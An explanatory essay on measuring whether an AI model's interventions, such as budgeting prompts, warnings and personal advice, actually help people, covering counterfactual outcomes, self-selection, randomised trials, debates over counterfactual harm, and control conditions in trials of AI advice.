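# Measuring whether an assistant's intervention helped when the alternative cannot be observed

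## Interventions by assistants and the missing comparison

An AI assistant intervenes in a decision whenever it does something to affect what a person chooses, such as answering a request for advice, sending a reminder, giving a warning, or starting a conversation unprompted. Whether the intervention helped is a causal question. Answering it requires comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person if the assistant had acted differently. The counterfactual cannot be observed. Economists and medical researchers have long faced this problem in studying job training, schooling and hospital care, and many of the tools for dealing with it come from their work. With assistants, the same problem arises in smaller and far more frequent decisions, such as whether to go for a walk or buy a pair of shoes.

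*Micro-randomised trial* (2021), a British government guide for makers of digital health products, sorts interventions by who starts them. The user starts a pull intervention, for instance by opening a chart or asking a question, and the system starts a push intervention. Reminders and warnings are mostly pushes. A reminder is about something the person already meant to do, and a warning points to a risk in what the person is about to do. The difference matters for measurement because people who ask for help choose when to do so, and therefore differ from people who don't ask. The software sets the timing of a push, and its developer can vary that timing on purpose.

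General-purpose assistants now also intervene without being asked. OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, in September 2026. A Dot keeps working after the user closes the chat, monitors ongoing work, suggests or completes next steps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). It can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user has connected. The service was limited to a $100-a-month plan until December, when OpenAI opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Even asking for permission is an intervention, because the request may lead a user to consider a purchase they weren't thinking of.

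OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that reads a user's bank and card accounts and helps with savings goals, and reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money. One sample plan caps dining out at $450 a month and has the user wait 24 hours before buying anything over $75. OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to create a benchmark for the feature, and the default model scored 79 out of 100. The score measures the quality of the answers, not whether the people who receive them end the year with more savings.

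A budgeting assistant is a simpler example. A user has told it about a savings goal and given it access to a bank card and a shopping app. At 11:40 one night, the user has a $90 pair of shoes in the basket, and the assistant can either show the savings goal on the screen or stay silent. It shows the goal, and the user closes the app without buying. The assistant's log for that night would be the same whether the prompt stopped the purchase, the user was only browsing, or the user will buy the shoes the next morning.

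### Two outcomes, one of them visible

The standard way to define an intervention's effect is to give each person two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the intervention and Y(0) without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). The statistician Paul Holland (1986) set out this framework, which he credited to Donald Rubin, in *Statistics and Causal Inference*. He used the term "fundamental problem of causal inference" for its central obstacle, which is that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect.

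The missing comparison is easy to overlook in everyday life. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on feels sure of the effect, but as Holland pointed out, that confidence assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. This is usually a safe assumption about a lamp, but it's less safe to assume that a tired person with a full basket would have bought everything without the assistant's prompt. Holland also insisted that an effect is always relative to some other cause. "The prompt saved $90" is therefore incomplete until somebody names the alternative, which might be silence, a generic tip or a block on the card.

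The table below shows what an all-seeing observer would record for six invented users. The outcome is the number of dollars each user saves in a month, and the intervention is a month of late-night prompts.

| User | Y(0), without prompts | Y(1), with prompts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Ben | 180 | 190 | +10 |
| Carla | 160 | 150 | −10 |
| Dev | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| Ewa | 40 | 60 | +20 |
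| Finn | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Mean | 110 | 120 | +10 |

A real observer sees only one of the two middle columns for each person and never sees the last. The average effect can sometimes still be estimated because, as the bottom row shows, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0), and different people can supply the two means. Whether the estimate is accurate depends on which people supply which mean.

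### Before and after, takers and refusers, and asking

The most tempting comparison, between a person's behaviour before and after the intervention, can show an improvement even when the intervention did nothing. Suppose a user spends $100 late at night in an ordinary month and $400 in a bad one, and each month has a one in four chance of being bad, independently of other months. The user turns to the budgeting assistant after a bad month, because that is when people look for help. Even if the assistant's prompts have no effect, expected spending in the following month is ¾ × $100 + ¼ × $400 = $175, a fall of more than half. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People picked out at an extreme tend to be nearer their usual level at the next measurement.

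A health programme in Camden, New Jersey, shows how much a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Teams of nurses, social workers and health workers supported patients who had been in and out of hospital. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care. Among patients in the programme, the probability of a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before. It fell about as much in the control group. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme's patients were back in hospital, against 61.7% of the control group. The trial could not exclude a small benefit, but it ruled out a reduction of more than about 6 points. The before-and-after result also depended on the baseline. When the researchers used the period 12 to 18 months before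 the programme instead, the probability of admission for the same patients rose by 29 points.

Finkelstein told MIT News that health interventions happen "almost by definition" at a time of unusually poor health or high cost. Any assistant that waits for a crisis before intervening also intervenes at an unusually bad time.

Comparing people who took the advice with people who didn't avoids that trap and falls into another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla, the careful savers, switch the prompts on, and Dev, Ewa and Finn leave them off. The first three save an average of $180 and the others $40, so the prompts look to be worth $140 a month. In fact their average effect on the people who chose them is zero. A short identity shows where the $140 comes from:

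mean of Y among takers − mean of Y among refusers = average effect on takers + (mean of Y(0) among takers − mean of Y(0) among refusers)

Here that is 140 = 0 + (180 − 40). The term in brackets is self-selection, the gap that would have existed with no prompts. In this example, self-selection also hides the fact that the refusers would have gained $20 each on average.

Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, measured the gap directly. They offered a wellness programme to 3,300 randomly chosen employees of the University of Illinois and withheld it from 1,534 others. In the year before it began, future participants already had medical costs $1,384 lower than non-participants. When the researchers compared participants with non-participants, as many earlier studies had done, they found savings in line with those studies, but their randomised comparison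 ruled those savings out. Only two of 42 first-year outcomes showed a significant effect: more people reported ever having had a health screening, and more believed that management cared about health and safety. The bias in comparing participants with non-participants persisted even after extensive adjustment for differences between the two groups, which is the usual remedy.

The remaining option is to survey the users, which is cheap. To answer "did it help?", they would have to compare two outcomes, but they have experienced only one, so they may well answer an easier question, such as whether the month went well. Suppose all six users get the prompts, and each says yes if they saved more than $100 that month. Ana, Ben and Carla say yes, although the prompts didn't increase their savings on average, while Dev, Ewa and Finn, who did benefit, say no.

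The pattern is invented, but evidence from employment programmes points the same way. In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) checked whether participants' verdicts on three American programmes tracked the impacts estimated from randomised experiments. They found essentially no relationship in two programmes and a modest positive one in the third, in Connecticut, and they suspect that the wording of the survey question explains the difference. In a related paper on one of the three, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, they found that verdicts did vary with how much service people had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how far things had changed since before. Participants seem to judge a programme by comparing their situation before and after it. Users are a poor source on what they would have done without a prompt, though they remain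 the best source on whether it was annoying or welcome.

### What random assignment repairs

All of these comparisons fail because something related to the outcome determined who received the intervention, when they received it, or what people said about it. Random assignment removes that connection. If a coin flip determines who gets the prompts, careful savers are equally likely to land in either group, and the bracketed term in the identity above is zero on average.

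There are 20 ways to pick three of the six users for the prompts. Picking Ana, Ben and Carla gives the misleading answer of +$140. Picking the other three, Dev, Ewa and Finn, gives −$120, because they then save $60 on average against $180 for the rest. Both answers are badly wrong, but their average is +$10, the true effect. The same holds for every draw and its opposite, so the 20 possible answers also average to the true effect. A single draw from only six people can still be far off, but with 6,000 people in the same proportions, half of them in each group, the typical error shrinks to about $2.

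*Hospital spending and 'regression to the mean'* (Finkelstein, 2020), a plain-language account of the Camden trial, explains that the control group shows what would have happened to the programme's patients over time without it. The control group shows this for the patients as a whole, but it does not show that Carla lost $10, and we can learn much less about any one person.

Randomization also guards against bias only in the comparison between the groups it created. In a later analysis of the Camden data, *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) found significantly lower readmission rates at 30 and 90 days among patients who engaged more. That may be a real benefit that the overall average diluted. But the trial randomized only the offer of the program, so this finding, unlike the original comparison, depends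 on assumptions about which control patients would have engaged.

### Moments, rules and horizons

A month of prompts is a coarse unit for software that can act at any minute. Researchers who build just-in-time adaptive interventions, systems that use a person's current state to decide when and how to offer support, have more precise terms. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (Zhang, Dziak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with an app for people trying to stop smoking. A decision point is a moment when the system could intervene or stay silent, which in this app comes roughly every two waking hours. The proximal outcome is the short-term response the intervention is meant to change, here whether the person used a coping strategy in the past hour. The distal outcome is the ultimate goal, here seven straight days without smoking by week 12.

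For the budgeting assistant, each late-night visit to a checkout is a decision point. Spending in the next half hour is a natural proximal outcome, and savings a year later are the distal outcome. A prompt can change the proximal outcome but not the distal one if the user buys the same item the next morning. Staying silent also counts as an action. The University of Michigan's *Advancing mobile health interventions* describes these systems as holding back when support is unnecessary or potentially harmful.

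A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. "After 10 p.m., if the basket is over $50 and the user is behind on the goal, prompt with probability 0.6, and otherwise stay silent" is a policy. A fixed if-then rule is a policy in which every probability is 0 or 1.

"Did the prompts help?" can mean several things, so a study has to choose the exact quantity it will estimate, called its estimand. The average effect is +$10 across all six users in the table, $0 among those who would switch the prompts on, and +$20 among those who would not. A developer deciding whether to make prompts the default needs the average for everyone, while one wondering whether current users benefit needs the average for those who opted in. Neither average gives the effect of one prompt on one night's spending.

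### Which difficulties more data can cure

Besides the missing counterfactual, measurement is hard because the outcomes that matter often come late, and some of them are rare. More data helps much more with some of these difficulties than with others, though people tend to treat them as one problem.

When users choose their own settings, collecting data from more of them doesn't supply the missing counterfactual. A million such users would fix the $140 figure to within a dollar or so without making it less misleading. With randomised data, each extra user reduces the chance error in the estimated average effect, but no number of other users can show what one particular person would have done under the alternative.

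Enrolling more people doesn't make a year pass sooner, and the product changes during the wait. Dots ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model at their launch in September 2026. By early December, Forlini reported, OpenAI had begun to route their tasks to other models and had released two newer ones. A trial that measured a full year's savings would therefore evaluate an assistant that no longer existed in that form. Researchers could instead measure something earlier and assume that it stands in for the later result, but a bigger sample cannot by itself make that assumption true.

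Rarity is the difficulty that more data can solve. If one user in 10,000 loses a home to debt in a given year, a year-long trial with 1,000 people in each group will most likely record no such loss, whatever effect the prompts have. Among the 200 million people who bring money questions to ChatGPT, the same rate would mean about 20,000 cases a year, which is plenty for a comparison if the prompts were assigned at random.

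## Whether a particular person was helped

The same average effect can come from very different effects on individuals. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) illustrates this with a drug trial in which 10% of patients die whether they take the drug or a placebo. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. The difference might not matter to a health authority, but it would matter to a patient who wants the drug only for pain relief.

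### What the average leaves open

Suppose a trial assigns the budgeting assistant's late-night prompts at random and records whether each user meets a savings goal for the month. With the prompts 60% meet it, and without them 50% do. The prompts help users who would meet the goal only with them, and harm users who would meet it only without them. Everyone else succeeds either way or fails either way. The trial results tie the shares together:

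share helped + share who succeed either way = 60%

share harmed + share who succeed either way = 50%

Subtracting one line from the other shows that the share helped is always 10 points larger than the share harmed, so it is at least 10%. It is at most 50%, because the prompts can only help users who would otherwise miss the goal, and those are half of the total. The share harmed is 10 points lower, so it lies between 0% and 40%. Every column of this table fits the trial perfectly:

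| Type of user | Least harm | Outcomes unrelated | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Harmed | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Succeed either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Fail either way | 40% | 20% | 0% |

A trial with a million users would confirm the 60% and the 50% but still give no reason to prefer one column over another. As *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, a trial shows the spread of outcomes with the treatment and without it, but not how each person's outcome with the treatment compares with that same person's outcome without it.

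Kallus (*What's the Harm?*, 2022) calls the share of people harmed the "fraction negatively affected" and gives its limits for any yes/no outcome. If p₁ is the success rate with the intervention and p₀ the rate without it, the share harmed is at least p₀ − p₁ (or zero if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁. Kallus proves that even unlimited data can't reduce this range to a single number unless, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options, having the intervention or not having it.

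If we assume that the prompts never cause anyone to miss the goal, they help exactly 10% of users, but these trial results cannot show whether the assumption is true. Recording more about users beforehand can narrow the range of possible answers without it. Suppose half the users have steady pay, and the prompts raise their success rate from 80% to 90%, while the other half have irregular pay and go from 20% to 30%. The overall rates are still 50% and 60%. But the prompts can harm at most 10% of users with steady pay, because only 10% of them miss the goal with the prompts. They can harm at most 20% of those with irregular pay, because only 20% would have met the goal without the prompts. Across all users, the prompts therefore harm at most 15% and help at most 25%.

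### Credit after the fact

Once the month is over, the developer also knows whether a given user had the prompts and whether that user met the goal. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define two probabilities that use this knowledge. The probability of necessity is the chance that a user who had the prompts and succeeded would have failed without them. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a user who had no prompts and failed would have succeeded with them. They also define the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which covers everyone and equals the share helped.

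Because the trial assigned the prompts at random, simple division gives the first two:

probability of necessity = share helped ÷ 60%, which is between 17% and 83%

probability of sufficiency = share helped ÷ 50%, which is between 20% and 100%

So if a user meets the goal with the prompts on, the chance that they would have missed it without the prompts could be anywhere from one in six to five in six. Tian and Pearl point out that lawsuits are often decided by the same question, because liability can depend on whether an injury would have happened anyway.

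### The dispute over counterfactual harm

Researchers disagree about whether a developer needs to know the share harmed. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, think so. They start from what they regard as the most widely accepted definition of harm, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe another definition, which they call interventionist, under which a treatment harms a patient if people with the same relevant features do worse on average with it than without it. They argue that medicine already works roughly this way. A doctor who chooses an accepted treatment has met the standard of care, even though some patients would have done better on the alternative.

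Richens and colleagues reply, in effect, that outcome rates don't show whether a treatment harmed people who would have recovered without it. In their example, half of untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The recovery rates are equal, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it. They say doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

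That example doesn't force a choice between the two views, because someone who cares only about recovery rates can choose either treatment when the rates are tied. The views lead to different choices when avoiding harm means fewer recoveries, for example if treatment 1 saved 78% instead of 80%. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, restate Dawid's position from 2000 that a decision needs only the probability of each outcome under each option, given what is known about the patient. Any other rule that uses the same information leads to fewer recoveries, and they find it hard to call that ethical.

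Supporters of the counterfactual view accept that drawback because they think causing a loss is worse than failing to prevent one. Richens and colleagues show that an action's expected gain equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, so someone who maximises the gain will accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. They propose weighting harm more heavily. In one of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the stake by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. If it maximises the expected return, it multiplies the stake by 20 and can turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 one. If it penalises variance, it never chooses the $10 trade, and may shrink or cancel the investment to avoid swings it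 didn't cause. If it penalises harm, it either makes the $10 trade or changes the stake, but never lowers Alice's expected return.

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) show in *Russian roulette* that giving harm extra weight can favor the more dangerous option. A player must choose between a six-chamber revolver and a seven-chamber one, each loaded with one bullet. A player who values lives saved by switching to the seven-chamber gun half as much as lives saved by staying with the six-chamber gun will pick the six-chamber gun, which is more likely to kill. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) respond in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* by applying the same numbers to bail decisions. Cash bail would prevent a new arrest for 14% of defendants and cause one for 12%, assuming that each defendant's two outcomes are unrelated. A judge who declines to impose bail on those figures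 doesn't look foolish. How much extra weight harm deserves, if any, depends on the setting.

With three or more options, counting the people harmed can also produce a circular ranking. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented tuberculosis example in which at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. The ranking is circular because each harm counts equally, whatever its size. Koch and colleagues show that preferences about harm can still be consistent, as long as they rank complete sets of potential outcomes and not only the outcomes that occur.

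Dawid and Senn also doubt that a person has two definite outcomes to compare. They think the idea makes sense only if the present state of the world fixes everything that follows. Whether a tired user buys the shoes may depend on a message that happens to arrive a second later. Gelman and Mikhaeil would therefore replace each fixed outcome with a probability before judging the options. Koch and colleagues find that, under mild conditions, this change removes the extra weight on harm, because some ordinary rule based on outcomes then gives the same recommendations.

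Consistency doesn't make harm measurable, though. Koch and colleagues confirm that a trial can determine the exact expected value of a decision only when that value is a sum of terms that each depend on one potential outcome. For a yes/no outcome, giving harm more weight than an equal benefit breaks this condition, so a developer who does this will usually get a range of possible expected values.

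### A minority that the average hides

Mueller and Pearl's main example is a drug that raises survival from 21% to 49% in a trial, for both men and women. In a later survey of people free to choose, 70% of men take the drug, and 70% of them survive, as do 70% of the men who avoid it. The men who choose the drug and survive are therefore 49% of all men. This matches the survival rate when all men in the trial's treatment group received the drug, so the men who would avoid it must all die if they receive it. They make up 30% of men, and 70% of them survive without the drug, so giving it to every man would kill 21% of all men, who would otherwise have lived. The same reasoning, applied to the survey's results for women, shows that the drug harms no women.

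Mueller and Pearl conclude that a developer needs counterfactual reasoning to find such harm. In their *Rejoinder* to a later commentary in which Mueller and Pearl made the same case, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) find the harm without it. They compute ordinary average effects separately for men who would choose the drug and men who would avoid it. The drug raises survival by 70 percentage points in one group and lowers it by 70 in the other. They also prove that, given the same data, the two approaches detect harm in exactly the same cases. Both analyses assume that the men in the survey resemble the men in the trial, and that a man responds to the drug the same way whether or not he chose it.

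The same test works on the budgeting assistant. Suppose 20% of users work night shifts and do their planned shopping at 11 p.m. The prompts interrupt them and lower their success rate from 70% to 40%, while everyone else's rate rises from 45% to 65%. The overall rates are again 50% and 60%, so the harm to night workers isn't visible in the average. Once the developer records who works nights, both sides recommend prompting only the others, which raises the overall success rate to 66%.

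If no recorded feature distinguishes the users whom the prompts harm, the outcome-based rule is to prompt everyone, because 60% of users reach the goal with prompts and 50% reach it without them. If one harmed user counts as much as two helped users, prompting is worthwhile only when it harms fewer than 10% of users, and the trial results are consistent with any figure from 0% to 40%. The outcome-based answer seems right for a savings prompt, because users who don't know which type they are have a better chance of reaching the goal with prompts. The argument for giving harm extra weight is more persuasive where people had no say in the intervention, as with bail. In either case, looking for features that identify the harmed users is more useful than settling how much weight harm deserves, because a policy based on such features can both reduce harm and raise the average outcome.

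### Warnings that people heed

When a warning works, the harm that would have shown it was needed doesn't happen. Suppose the budgeting assistant warns 100 users that a purchase will leave them overdrawn before the rent is due, and that 30 of them would overdraw without the warning. Eighty users heed it and don't overdraw. The other 20 ignore it, and if their risk is typical, six of them overdraw. The log then shows six overdrafts after 100 warnings, which looks like 94 false alarms, although only 70 of the warnings were unnecessary. If everyone had heeded the warning, the log would show no overdrafts, and all 100 warnings would look like false alarms.

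Looking only at people who ignored the warning isn't a reliable solution, because they may know something the assistant doesn't, such as that a payment is about to arrive. Withholding some warnings at random solves the problem, where that is ethically acceptable. In this example, 70% of unwarned users and 94% of warned users would avoid an overdraft. By the formulas above, the warning helps between 24% and 30% of users. This range is much narrower than for the savings prompts because almost everyone who is warned avoids an overdraft. Since a warning about an overdraft is unlikely to cause one, the true figure is probably close to 24%, which would mean that about a quarter of the 94 apparent false alarms prevented an overdraft.

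A count of overdrafts would miss other harms a warning can cause, such as stopping someone from buying a train ticket to a job interview.

### Good advice with bad results

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when luck played a large part. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students read descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with the results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. They still rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first study with 692 people instead of the original 20 and again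 found that outcomes affected the ratings.

The bias may also affect people before the outcome is known. Lewis and Simmons (2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high, and suggested that this is because they anticipate the outcome. Raising a user's chance of keeping up with the rent from 10% to 20% prevents as many missed payments, on average, as raising it from 80% to 90%. But most users whose chance rises to only 20% will still miss a payment, and may conclude that the assistant was useless.

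An alternative is to judge advice by what the adviser knew at the time. An assistant that recommends the option with a 90% chance of success gives good advice even to the one user in ten for whom that option fails. This standard is fairer, and a reviewer can apply it to a single conversation without waiting for the result. OpenAI's benchmark for financial answers uses much the same standard.

Judging advice only by its reasoning rewards sound arguments that don't help. A well-argued case for saving more earns full marks even if the user ignores it or was going to save more anyway. Giving extra support to patients who keep returning to hospital was a sensible idea, but in Camden it didn't measurably reduce readmissions. So the standard has to include evidence about effects. Advice was good if, on the evidence then available, giving it offered the person better prospects than saying something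 else or staying silent. Evidence the assistant could easily have obtained should count too. Otherwise, the assistant could excuse bad advice about a large purchase on the grounds that it never asked when the rent was due.

### Trials in one person

Sometimes a person can serve as their own comparison. In an N-of-1 trial, one person switches between an intervention and an alternative many times, usually in random order. Guyatt and colleagues proposed the design in 1986 as a more rigorous version of what doctors already do when they try one drug and then another. *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials* (Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in the simplest case, the difference between a person's mean outcome with the intervention and without it is an unbiased estimate of the average effect on that person.

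The simplest case requires that the person's outcomes follow the same pattern throughout the trial, apart from random variation, and that the intervention in one period doesn't affect later ones. These conditions are most plausible for a stable, chronic problem and a treatment that takes effect and wears off quickly. Randomizing the order of treatments doesn't guarantee them. Piccininni and colleagues describe comparing two vaccines in one person. If the first gives lifelong immunity, researchers can learn nothing about the second from the trial. Researchers can handle some carryover if they know how long it lasts. *Instrumental Variable Approach to Estimating Individual Causal Effects in N-of-1 Trials* (2023) analyses trials of whether alcohol triggers an irregular heartbeat. It allows for effects lasting one day because the body usually eliminates alcohol within 12 hours.

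A budgeting assistant could run such a trial by prompting the user on a random half of nights. If spending varies by about $40 from night to night, 60 nights give a standard error of about $10, too large to distinguish an average saving of $10 a night from nothing. With 240 nights, the standard error falls to about $5. Carryover is a bigger problem. If a prompt leads the user to put off buying shoes until the next night, when the assistant is silent, the prompts will appear to reduce spending even though the total hasn't changed.

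Even a perfect N-of-1 trial gives the average effect over one person's nights, not the effect on any particular night. If a user buys something on 70% of silent nights and 40% of prompted ones, the prompts prevented a purchase on between 30% and 60% of prompted nights, but the trial cannot show whether they did so on the night of the $90 shoes.

A person making a one-off decision, such as whether to marry or resign, can't alternate between having the assistant's advice and not having it, because nobody can unhear advice, and acting on it changes the circumstances of any second attempt. Researchers can randomly choose which people in a similar group receive advice, compare their outcomes with those of the rest, and calculate what shares of people the advice could have helped and harmed. But they can't identify which individuals were helped or harmed, so they can't tell whether a particular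 person who resigned would have been happier staying.

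## Trials of AI advice and the choice of control condition

A trial that gives an AI's advice to a random half of its participants still has to settle what the other half gets. The estimated effect is the difference between the two halves, so a different control condition produces a different effect, even when the assistant and its users stay the same. For the budgeting assistant, the main options are these:

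| What the control group gets | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Do people save more with the assistant than if the developer had left them alone? |
| A place on a waiting list | Do people save more with the assistant than while waiting for it? |
| Usual care, meaning the help people would ordinarily have | Does the assistant add anything to bank alerts, web searches and friends? |
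| A neutral conversation with the same AI | Does advice about money help more than talking to the AI about something else? |
| A human adviser | Does the assistant do as well as a person? |

People in a control group that gets nothing from the researchers can still ask a friend or search the web, so in practice they often get usual care. People on a waiting list can do the same, but they also know help is coming. If some of them put off changing their habits until it arrives, the trial will overstate how much the assistant helped.

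If the control group has a neutral conversation with the chatbot, both groups get the attention, the novelty and the hope of feeling better that come with any chatbot. The trial then cannot detect the effect of simply talking to the chatbot. A comparison with a human adviser has a similar limitation, because equal outcomes could mean that both helped or that neither did. A developer deciding whether to launch the assistant should generally compare it with usual care, since that is what users would otherwise have.

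### Offering an assistant and using it

Some people who receive an assistant never use it. Intention-to-treat analysis still includes them, because it compares everyone assigned to the assistant with everyone assigned to the control. Including non-users dilutes the estimated effect, but excluding them would reintroduce self-selection.

An encouragement design randomises only access to the assistant, or a recommendation to use it, and leaves people free to decide. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, used one at a large public hospital in China, in a month-long trial covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. Among patients booked with participating doctors, a random half got access to a medical chatbot before the appointment, and 17% of those used it. Access lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. That is the intention-to-treat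 effect. If access made no difference to people who ignored the chatbot, the 17% who used it must account for the whole change:

effect of access = share who use the chatbot when they can × average effect on those people

Dividing 4.6 by 0.17 gives a reduction of 27 points among users. The division also multiplies the margin of error by about six. The result applies only to the kind of patient who accepts such an offer, and in this hospital those patients were more often young, male and employed.

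Neither number shows that the chatbot helped. The chatbot attached warnings to most mentions of medicines but recommended tests freely. Patients with access to it had fewer prescriptions, more tests and lower satisfaction. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether these patients were better off, because some of the prescriptions they didn't receive may have been appropriate.

When everyone already has the assistant, researchers can instead randomise who receives a recommendation. Of the six invented users from earlier, Ana, Ben and Carla switch the prompts on unasked. Suppose a recommendation persuades Dev to do so too, but not Ewa or Finn. Across many users in these proportions, average savings would be $115 with the recommendation and $110 without it, and the share using the prompts would rise from three in six to four in six. Dividing the $5 difference in savings by the one-sixth difference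 in use gives $30, the effect on Dev. Economists call this a local average treatment effect. It doesn't measure the effect on people who would use the prompts anyway or who never would, and here it is three times the average effect across all six users.

The calculation goes wrong if the offer changes behaviour other than by increasing use. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with Alibaba's customer service agents, also discusses this risk. For example, a notification recommending the prompts might remind Finn of the savings goal even though Finn leaves the prompts off. The result also depends on how use is defined. In *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026), more than 90% of the MBA students assigned to talk to an AI tool before a class did so, but only 38% to 67%, depending on the session, talked for the ten minutes that counted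 as qualifying use. The calculation counts any effect of a five-minute conversation as an effect of the longer ones.

An intervention can also affect people who did not receive it. Doctors who saw many chatbot users might have started prescribing less to everyone, which would have shrunk the difference between their patients with and without access. Chen and colleagues therefore randomised the doctors as well, so that some had no patients with access. Patients without access fared the same with both sets of doctors, which suggests that the effect did not spread. All of these designs assign each person once or twice, whereas randomising again at every prompt measures the narrower effect of intervening at a single moment.

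### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used a neutral conversation as the control in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant picked a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

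Eight versions dealt with the chosen topic. They covered every combination of three features in a 2×2×2 design: extra emphasis on safety, specific and actionable advice, and access to the participant's personal details. In the ninth version, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest. Participants filled in questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later, when about 95% of them returned.

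At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. In the control group, which had received advice about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. Access to personal details raised the first group's rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two features made no reliable difference.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, the score was slightly lower in the advice groups than in the control group. By the follow-up the gap had closed, to 0.02 points with a margin of error of about 0.06. Without the hobby group, almost every result would have invited a different conclusion:

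| Result in the advice groups | Likely conclusion without a control | Result in the hobby group |
|---|---|---|
| 75.6% followed the advice | A serious problem makes people act on what an AI recommends | 59.5% followed advice about hobbies |
| Well-being got a brief lift from the conversation | Advice makes people feel better | A larger lift |
| Well-being was back near its starting level after 2–3 weeks | The benefit of advice wears off | The same |
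| People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't | The advice works if people act on it | The same, with a gap at least as large |
| 6–8% worsened clinically | AI advice harms about one person in 14 | About the same rate |

The comparison between followers and non-followers is the most misleading of these. At the follow-up, followers were ahead by 0.11 in the advice groups and by 0.17 in the hobby group. Advice about a hobby seems unlikely to do more for well-being than advice about a marriage or a job. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better, or that people inclined to report one good thing also report another.

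The last row refers to two short screening tests, one for depression and one for anxiety. Between 6% and 8% of people in each condition crossed the threshold for likely illness, or worsened by at least two points. That rate would look alarming without the control group, which had a similar one. The similarity doesn't prove the advice safe, because only about 240 people in the hobby group completed both sessions, so the trial could easily have missed an increase of two or three percentage points.

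### What following advice measures

Advice-following is at best a measure of an assistant's influence, which can be good or bad. It is attractive as a measure because it is easy to ask about and seems to show that the assistant matters in people's lives. In this trial, people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, and following the advice brought no detectable advantage over a chat about hobbies.

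The share of people who follow the advice is a rough measure even of influence, because some might have done the same thing anyway. The hobby group can't show how many, since it received different advice. A better test would have the assistant write advice for everyone, deliver it to a random half, and later ask both halves what they had done. Suppose the budgeting assistant recommends a monthly transfer into savings. If 75% of those who see the advice set up the transfer, and 60% of those who never see it do so, the advice raised the share by 15 percentage points. A developer who counted only the 75% would have an incentive to recommend whatever users were already about to do.

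The 75.6% also rests on people's own reports. Someone who remembers being told to exercise more, and went for one walk, might say yes.

### When the control group also talks to an AI

Everyone in the trial talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. If simply having such a conversation raises or lowers well-being for weeks, the effect occurs in both groups and cancels out. The evidence supports the claim that, after two to three weeks, discussing a personal problem with the AI was no better than discussing a hobby with it. The second half of the paper's full title, "but it does not improve their well-being", is a broader claim. Testing it would require a group that had no AI conversation, or one that discussed the same problem with a friend.

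The trial also covered only one conversation with one model, in a general population rather than among people in crisis. A separate filter blocked 0.09% of the model's messages because they looked harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of them.

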